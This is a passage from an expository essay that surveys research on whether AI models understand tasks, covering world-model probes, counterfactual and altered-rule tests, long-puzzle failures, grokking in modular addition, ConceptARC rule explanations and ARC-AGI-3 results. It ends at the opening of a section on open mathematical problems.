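Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models only on taxi directions through a street network with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and the moves between them, such as north or southwest. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random drives. On new trips, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

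Legal moves are weak evidence of a map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

They therefore looked at longer stretches of driving. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, any directions that are legal after one route are legal after the other. On a measure of whether the models treated such routes alike, where 1 is perfect, the random-drive model scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-drive model's routes implied. Some of its streets were labelled northwest but ran east, and others would have needed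 flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

Finally, they forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing the chosen move with a random legal one. The table shows the share of trips the models still completed validly.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
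| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random drives | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-drive model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. The model also used this information. In 200 test cases, they edited the activations to encode a different intersection, one move from the destination. The model then chose the right move from the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections and never when they made no edit.

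They concluded that the model had a good map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on it. The model packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the representation of a wrong intersection can become more active, and the model then makes a move that would be legal from there. This happened mostly on long trips that were still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of all situations in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the map test. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the share of trips with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on their hardest detour test rose only from 63% to 72%.

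A driver with a perfect street map who is wrong about which corner they're at will also try to turn into streets that don't exist. Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes, but this couldn't rule out that explanation, because a lost driver's errors aren't spread evenly.

Their verdict holds up better for the two models trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections in those models, although Vafa and colleagues' own probe, which used a different measure, had found the current intersection in over 90% of examples for all three models. So the detour test ranked the models correctly, but the impossible streets in the third model's map didn't mean that its internal map was bad.

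A functional theorist can still hold that the random-drive model understands Manhattan imperfectly, since the function it computes includes impossible turns. A mechanistic theorist can answer that it understands the street layout but is bad at tracking its position. The difference matters for fixing the model. If the problem is that it gets lost, training it on more long trips would probably help, and Beckmann and colleagues suggest trying this.

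### Orbits without Newton

Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter of its original strength. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits learns anything like this law.

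Researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly in new ones. They then trained it further to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger version of this test, with thousands of solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

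A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a model can't work out the force on the planet from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test orbit in the training data, which left distance as the only thing that changed within an orbit. The strange formulas deserve less weight than the poor predictions, because the search could combine only a few operations, such as sines and exponentials, and had to return a formula even if the predictions followed none.

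Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with a separate token for each, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the tokens represented positions only roughly, which made it very hard for the model to learn a law that depends on distance.

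Liu and colleagues then trained models on simplified orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding noise to past positions. They tested how well they could read various quantities from the activations, with 1 as a perfect score. In a model given the last 100 positions, the measurements of the ellipse scored about 0.998 and the forces about 0.9. When a model was given only the last two positions, the forces scored about 0.999 and the ellipse about 0.9. The model given 100 positions predicted orbits better, so predicting well did not require it to learn Newton's law.

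These scores measure what information the models contained, not whether they used it. But they suggest that a model can fail to learn Newton's law and still learn a good deal about orbits. Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse-fitting model as a mere curve-fitter, which seems harsh. Kepler understood something about planets, although he couldn't have calculated the force on one. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Kepler-like model would fail on unfamiliar kinds of motion, and if so, its understanding would be narrow. EQUATION is narrow too, since it can't predict how far a stone falls on the Moon.

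Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force task on three LLMs, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but labelled the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem not to have recognised that it applied. A physics student might also miss this in an unlabelled column of numbers.

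### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other LLMs on 11 kinds of task, each in its usual form and with a changed rule. The models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where 36 + 25 is 62 instead of 61, and worked with a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. Other tasks involved chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords for a retuned guitar. To check that a model had grasped the new rule, the researchers asked something easier, such as which number follows 38 in base 9 (40). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did much worse on the altered tasks than on the usual ones.

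But it mostly did better than chance, and models that did well on the usual tasks tended to do well on the altered ones too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can occur together.

In "Reasoning or Reciting?", the best evidence that the models were reciting is which changes lowered their scores most. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, but all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in either. GPT-4 did best on a retuned guitar when the tuning was one that guitarists often use. A general method of adding should work as well in base 9 as in base 8, but a model that partly recalls sums it has seen should do better in the bases that appear more often in its training text.

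Reasoning models from 2025 are much better at following a changed rule, at least in code. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), o4-mini and QwQ-32B almost always predicted correctly what a program would do after a stated change, but they got fewer than half right when they first had to work out a hidden value. For instance, if a program adds a secret number to its input and turns 3 into 10, a model has to infer that the number is 7 before it can work out that 5 would have become 12. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested newer models on long, open-ended questions about imagined changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six models were far from perfect.

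The two studies didn't repeat Wu and colleagues' tasks, so they can't show how much the original gap has shrunk. Their results suggest that the gap has moved to harder questions, where a low score may reflect the question's difficulty as much as its novelty.

A similar dispute concerns Mitchell's letter puzzles, such as changing "pqrs" the way "abc" became "abd". *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that Martha Lewis and Mitchell (2024) compared 136 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that people did significantly better than all three. The largest share of people's errors, 39%, came from applying some other rule. For example, someone who turns "pqrs" into "pqrd" has sensibly assumed that the last letter always becomes "d".

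Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that LLMs can solve these puzzles with a reordered alphabet too. GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could write and run code to find each letter's position. On this view, the models had trouble with counting along an unfamiliar alphabet rather than with seeing the analogy. This is a good answer for the alphabet puzzles, but it doesn't explain another result that *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes, in which solvers filled in the missing cell of a grid of digits. Moving the blank away from the bottom right corner made little difference to people, but the GPT models struggled.

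### School mathematics with new numbers

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made smaller changes to a well-known set of school mathematics problems to build GSM-Symbolic (2024). They turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, as *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) explains. The new versions had different names and numbers, and *Reason from Future* (2025) describes harder ones with one or two extra conditions. The models tested did worse on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that LLMs match patterns instead of reasoning.

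Small drops on 100 problems can easily be due to chance. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, its score will typically vary by about three percentage points from one set of 100 to another. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-tested 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the drop in several models. A pupil who can work out the cost of 3 pens at 4 pounds each may make an arithmetic mistake with 37 pens at 48 pounds, even though they know to multiply. Only two of the 20 models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

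Memorisation may still have helped with the original problems. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay* identified a direction in models' activations that affected how well they reasoned. Suppressing it lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on the originals, as expected if the models could partly recall the original answers. Even so, a model that remembers some answers and can work out new ones is like most pupils who have done past papers.

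### The dispute over long puzzles

Another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing length. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, which is 7 moves for three disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and giving them the algorithm didn't help.

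*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the study had tested how much the models could write. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution for fifteen disks takes about 330,000, more than these models could produce in one answer. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models including o3 and Claude Opus 4 nearly always got it right in a preliminary test. This shows that the format mattered, but it is weak evidence of understanding because the program appears in many textbooks. The output limit also can't explain failures with eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens.

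River Crossing, another of the puzzles, had a worse problem, because the study counted the models' failures on versions that have no solution. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The researchers responded by limiting their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

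*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) retested models on both puzzles. They could solve River Crossing with over 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time. More pairs don't always make River Crossing harder, which helps reconcile the conflicting results on that puzzle. With a boat that holds four, any number of pairs can cross by repeating the same few trips, but three pairs with a two-person boat need an exact plan.

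The Tower of Hanoi results may come from occasional slips. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete seven disks (127 moves) 53% of the time, eight disks 28% and ten disks 0.6%. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model's accuracy per move stays the same. Slips would also explain why giving models the algorithm didn't help, since a model that already knows the method can still make mistakes in carrying it out.

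Slips don't explain all the failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* notes that the models wrote much less once a puzzle was beyond them, and suggests that they had in effect recognised this and reduced their effort. A person might well also give up if they had to write out 32,767 moves.

### Competence and performance

Understanding a task seldom fully guarantees success at it, though people who infer a lack of understanding from such failures assume that it does. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished people's competence, which is what they know about their language, from their performance, which is what they do with it when they may be tired or distracted. Someone who knows English grammar can still lose track of a long sentence.

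The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a fair comparison has to give people and machines similar constraints or adapt the task to each. In one of his examples, a network labels images as something recognizable, such as a robin, where people see meaningless patterns. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had found that people could often guess the network's label when they, like the network, had to choose from a list, so some of the apparent difference had come from asking people and machines different questions.

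Andrew Lampinen (2023) found another unequal comparison in research on nested clauses. People had seemed to handle deep nesting better than language models, but only the people had received instructions and practice with feedback. When Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with some examples, it did better than the people had, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

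A failure is stronger evidence against understanding when a system that did understand would be less likely to fail. If a system with the relevant competence would fail a long puzzle 80% of the time and one without it would always fail, a failure multiplies the odds against competence by only 1.25. If the competent system would fail 5% of the time, a failure multiplies them by 20. A tester who wants to learn from failures should therefore keep the task short and its numbers small, and give the system everything it needs except the rule.

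Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to base 9 given enough time, even if they made mistakes in a hurry. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in accuracy between base 10 and base 9 but didn't close it. This makes lack of practice a less convincing explanation for the gap, though one can still object that GPT-4 couldn't work through problems at as much length as later reasoning models can.

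### The ways people fail

People who understand a task still fail at it in systematic ways. Suppose all flowers need water and roses need water. Many people accept the conclusion that roses are flowers, but it doesn't follow, as they will see if they replace "roses" with "dogs". Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 10% of the time when it wasn't.

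In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave syllogisms and two other kinds of logic problem to people and to several language models. The people and the models were both more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. Wu and colleagues had similarly found that models made more mistakes when the premises of an argument were false. If belief bias shows that LLMs don't reason, it shows the same about people. It seems more sensible to conclude that both can reason about arguments but that their beliefs sometimes interfere.

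Readers can fail to follow nested clauses. "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated" lacks a verb for "the maid", but Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported in 1999 that readers found such sentences about as acceptable as the complete versions. The usual explanation is that readers run out of memory, since they have no trouble with one clause inside another.

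Long multiplication is similar. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit multiplications, before any adding. A careful person who gets each one right 99% of the time will get all 64 right only about 53% of the time. We wouldn't conclude from a wrong answer that this person doesn't understand multiplication.

None of this shows that a model that fails in these ways understands. A person who fails at long multiplication gets credit for understanding because they succeed at short multiplication, can explain why the method works and can find the mistake when they check. The comparison with people removes an argument against the model, but concluding that the model understands still requires evidence about the model itself.

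### Failures that do point to a heuristic

A failure is much more informative when someone predicted the wrong answer in advance. Suppose a tester suspects that a model ignores the instruction to use base 9 and adds in base 10. If so, the model should answer 61 to 36 + 25 instead of the correct 62. If an ordinary slip would produce the base-10 answer one time in ten, five wrong answers would all match it by chance only once in 100,000. BERT's errors on HANS, the test of sentences with misleading word overlap, were of this kind, since BERT mostly gave the answer that word overlap suggested.

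It also helps to compare cases that are equally hard for anyone who knows the rule. Models do worse when the blank in a grid of digits is in an unusual place or when a problem uses an uncommon number base, which raises doubt about whether they are using the rule. An error on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle doesn't raise the same doubt, because length makes the puzzle harder whatever method the solver uses.

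Another check is to remove a suspected obstacle without changing the problem. GPT-4 did better on reordered alphabets when it could run code to find a letter's position, and the taxi model made fewer illegal moves when researchers strengthened its internal representation of its location. Both improvements suggest that the obstacle was hiding an ability. If removing every plausible obstacle makes no difference, it is more likely that the model lacks the ability.

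The orbit model's errors are harder to classify. They count against the idea that it had learned Newton's law, but no one had predicted them from a particular heuristic, so they don't show what the model did instead. In the same study, Vafa and colleagues did test a particular heuristic, using Othello. They suspected that models trained to predict legal moves would treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. They trained five types of network on Othello and then on small, made-up tasks about the board. All five gave more similar answers for boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different ones, as predicted.

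Even a confirmed prediction like this shows only that the heuristic has some influence. The taxi model also has similar representations for intersections with the same legal moves, yet it still has an accurate map that distinguishes them. Beckmann and colleagues found that this grouping protects the model, because when it mistakes one intersection for a similar one, its next move is usually still legal.

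## What success outside the training data shows

A model's errors can point to a particular heuristic, as BERT's did on HANS, but correct answers can only rule heuristics out. In a few small networks, researchers have found the procedure that produces the answers, so they can compare it with what they would infer from the score.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

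The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on unseen ones, as if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on unseen sums changed little over thousands of passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

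The network had learned to represent numbers as angles. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are about 3.19° apart, which puts 55 at 175.2° and 71 at 226.2°. These angles add up to 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. Subtracting 113 is unnecessary because 0 comes after 112 on the circle.

The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines them using a formula from school trigonometry, along with the matching formula for sines:

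cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The cosine is 1 when the angle is zero and lower otherwise. On the circle above, 13 would score 1 and 14 would score 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. If the five circles count equally, 13 scores a total of 5 and 14 scores about −2.

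Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, the network did no better than chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

Once researchers knew the method, they could measure how it had developed. It had grown gradually during the long period when the test score hardly moved, and the score rose suddenly later, as the network lost its memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this to competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, which differ in how efficient they are under weight decay, a steady pressure during training to keep the network's numbers small. This account correctly predicted that a network could also go back from generalising to memorising. A tester who had only the scores would have missed the general method while it was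 forming.

The unseen sums were in-distribution, since they came from the same set of pairs as the training sums. Success on them rules out a table of memorised sums but doesn't show how the network would handle other kinds of input. However, the training and test sums together cover every possible pair, so the results show almost the whole function the network computes. The researchers had to look inside the network to find out how it computes that function.

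### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some of the networks used the method above, which the researchers call the clock, and others used a different method, the pizza.

A clock face shows how the two methods differ. To add 1 and 3, the clock method adds their angles, 30° and 90°, and gets 120°, the position of 4. The pizza method finds the point halfway between 1 and 3, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 2. Other pairs that add up to 4 on a clock, such as 12 and 4 or 10 and 6, have their halfway points on the same line, which runs from 2 to 8. Every answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which line is closest to the halfway point. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

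This method fails for 11 + 5. Those numbers are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, which is on every line. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

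Both methods can add almost perfectly, so right answers don't distinguish them. But a pizza network gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, and a clock network doesn't. After the researchers isolated a single circle in one network, the formula for the pizza method explained 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. They could therefore identify the method partly from the outputs. If the scores count as part of the output, the two networks compute slightly different functions.

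Small differences in design determined which method a network learned. The clock method requires multiplying the inputs, which is easier for networks with a component called attention. As the researchers varied the strength of attention, the method that networks learned changed abruptly.

Later work disputes whether these are two processes. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found the pizza's disc-shaped pattern in a clock network too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. Similarly, each group of neurons in these networks favours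 a set of evenly spaced answers, about four apart in one case, and the groups together single out the right one.

Whether the networks use one process or two depends on how much detail counts, as with the versions of EQUATION that multiply in different orders. Either way, they have a general method for adding rather than a lookup table. Their scores on unseen sums were good evidence of that, but couldn't show which general method they used.

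### A perfect score on new combinations

*Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) tested networks on combinations deliberately left out of the training data. Each picture showed one coloured object on a black background, and the network had to move the object left or up. In training, the networks saw red squares, blue squares and red crosses move up, but only red squares move left. The hardest test was to move a blue cross left. A network that had learned colour, shape and movement separately should be able to do this by recombining them. Researchers call this kind of learning compositional.

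Of the six network designs the researchers tried, four produced no correct pictures on this test, but one got every picture right. They had built that network to move only whole rows and columns of pixels, and its last layer showed where it had copied each pixel from. It moved background pixels along with the object's, so it had not learned to pick out an object and move it. When they trained the same design to rotate objects, it learned the familiar combinations but failed on new ones.

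They conclude that a high OOD score isn't enough to show compositional learning. They say a tester must also look inside the network and check that its features correspond to the parts of the task and that it has learned the rules for combining them. They expect such a network to have fairly few distinct, reusable features and to succeed outside the training data on a range of tasks.

The criterion would have ruled out this network, but a better behavioural test might have done so too. If the pictures had contained a second object that was supposed to stay still, a network that moves whole rows and columns would often have moved both. With only one object, moving it alone could give the same picture as moving its surroundings with it, just as shape and position gave the same answer for the stars and moons. The experiment therefore shows that success on one OOD test can be misleading, but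 not that this is true of every OOD test.

The requirement for a small number of distinct features is also open to question. A network might reliably combine shapes and movements using features that nobody can separate or name. It would then fail the criterion because of how its knowledge is arranged, even if it could do everything the criterion is meant to guarantee.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis knew that moving an object left keeps its rows intact, and their network succeeded because they built this knowledge into it. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which discounts built-in knowledge, the network would earn little credit for the result.

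### Right answers from unintended rules

Nobody can read the rule a large model uses off its last layer, but one can ask the model to state a rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles based on Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and their designers meant them to be easy for people.

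The models received the puzzles as grids of numbers that stood for colours, while people saw them as pictures. The models could also run code. The table gives the share of puzzles each solved, and how many of the right answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended.

| Solver | Right grids | Share of right grids with a wrong or unintended rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
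| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The designers had given each colour an arbitrary code number, and Claude's rule relied on these numbers. It found the colours that appeared least often, put their numbers in order and took the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer to the puzzle, but it doesn't always pick the middle colour. For a row coded 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. For 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2, but Claude's still gives 5.

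The comparison with people is weakened because about 19% of their rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, the figure for people would be about 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the table suggests. People might also have used more unintended rules if they had seen numbers instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this.

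As Claude's account of carrying the 1 showed, a model's explanation may not describe what it did. But in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid followed from the stated rule. They also gave each model some puzzles three times. All three rules fell into the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) only about 55% of the time, so a model may not solve a given puzzle the same way each time.

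When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of numbers, the models did much worse, but their scores now understated their ability, because they had often found the rule but couldn't apply it correctly. o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles and stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%.

### The design of ARC-AGI-3

ARC puzzles also became less novel as models trained on more data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names for ARC's number codes in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This suggests its training data contained a good deal of ARC material. Developers can also have a model generate and solve huge numbers of similar puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. Even a secret puzzle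 may then closely resemble ones the model has trained on.

In March 2026 the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a different kind of test made up of 135 small games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Players get no instructions and have to discover even the aim of each game. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine things that players learned earlier. Only 25 of the games are public. The designers made the 110 private games to differ from the public ones.

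A player could finish a game by trying moves until something worked. The scoring discourages this by counting actions:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is roughly the median number of actions needed by people who finished the level, and a is the number the AI system needed. If h is 10 and a is 20, the score is 25%. If a is 100, the score is 1%. A cap limits how much a system can gain by beating people, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

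ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put humans at 100% and frontier AI at 0.26%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, so the human figure doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100% on the scoring formula. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out that the figures for people and machines aren't on the same scale. But the models certainly did badly. The highest launch score *ARC-AGI-3* lists is 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

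Researchers at Duke University built a harness, a program that manages what a model sees and remembers as it plays. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but it still scored 0% on another. The model could read the grid and make moves once people had supplied a suitable way of playing, so trouble with the grid or the controls couldn't explain all of the failures.

### How models failed, and how one succeeded by mistake

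In May 2026 the foundation analysed 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* finds that the models often identified what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus had identified which key turned the container and which applied the paint, but it never combined the two.

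The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were the arcade game Breakout, and wasted its actions as a result.

In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions even though it was acting on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The level happened to be easy enough for this to work. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Anyone who saw only the first level would have had good reason to think Opus understood the game.

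These descriptions rely on the models' written reasoning. AI tools analyzed it first, and people checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs because it supplied none in the scored runs. The models' actions are on record, though, and Opus's failure on the second level is hard to explain if it had understood the first.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results under the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every model, and results with the features that developers provide for managing a model's memory.

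| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits Opus 5 with strong logical reasoning, and The Decoder reports that the model wrote equations to describe reflections in a game. OpenAI responded by reporting a higher ARC-AGI-3 score for its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise older material instead of cutting it off. Chollet accepted general features that any customer can use, as long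 as developers report them, but not harnesses designed for the benchmark.

This casts some doubt on the May analysis. GPT-5.5 kept going back to Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of settling on an idea, as a model might if it lost most of its reasoning after each move. If its harness did discard that reasoning, some of its failures may have come from the loss rather than an inability to work out the game.

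The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected that the number of actions would still distinguish people from AI.

Astra also wrote itself compact notes in a notation it invented for each game. One read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gave the turn and the player's position, load and direction. Other notes listed the order in which to extend and shorten parts of a mechanism. When Astra could run code, it wrote programs to model each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, added the rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

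Faisal (2026) reports the newest result in *ARC Prize 2026*, a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's memory features. Tufa Labs won the foundation's contest for open-source systems with a score of 72.56%.

### What Astra's results rule out

Astra can't have been replaying solutions to games it had seen, unless the private games had leaked. The foundation sees a small risk of a leak from the set it used, because models play those games through their developers' servers. Replay would be enough to solve the public games. The foundation released a program, a real equivalent of LOOK-UP, that scores 100% on them by repeating moves that people had made.

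For this reason, the public scores near 100% in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* don't by themselves show that a system worked out the games. Some of the listed systems do build a program that models the game, and one acts on a proposed rule only if the rule accounts for everything seen so far. But on the public games, such a system can get the same score as a replay program.

Random play wouldn't produce Astra's results either. The designers accepted a level only if random play would win it at most once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for the easy opening levels. To finish in fewer actions than most people, a player has to use what it sees to predict the effects of moves it hasn't yet made.

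Practice on similar games is harder to exclude. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. The foundation knows that this could raise scores, but has not reported that OpenAI did it. If OpenAI did, Astra's success would be weaker evidence that it can learn any unfamiliar task. But even a chess player who has practised for years has to understand the position on the board, so the success would still be good evidence that Astra worked out the particular games it played.

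The notes are evidence of a world model, an internal representation that preserves the game's structure and that the system uses. Under the standard harness, Astra carries information from one turn to the next through these notes, so they probably affect its play. The best test would be to change a note, for instance to "facing east", and see whether the next move changed to match, as it did when researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. The near-perfect scores are harder to explain this way, because OpenAI's memory features preserve reasoning that the foundation can't see.

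Astra's score also depended heavily on how it was tested. Under the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With OpenAI's memory features, it was at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. A tester who used only the standard harness at the low setting would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has this ability, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

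### Proofs of open problems

Unlike a private game, whose designers already know how to win it, an open problem in mathematics has no known answer. In 2026 AI systems solved many such problems, including some of the most famous. They could not have retrieved these proofs, because nobody had written them before.

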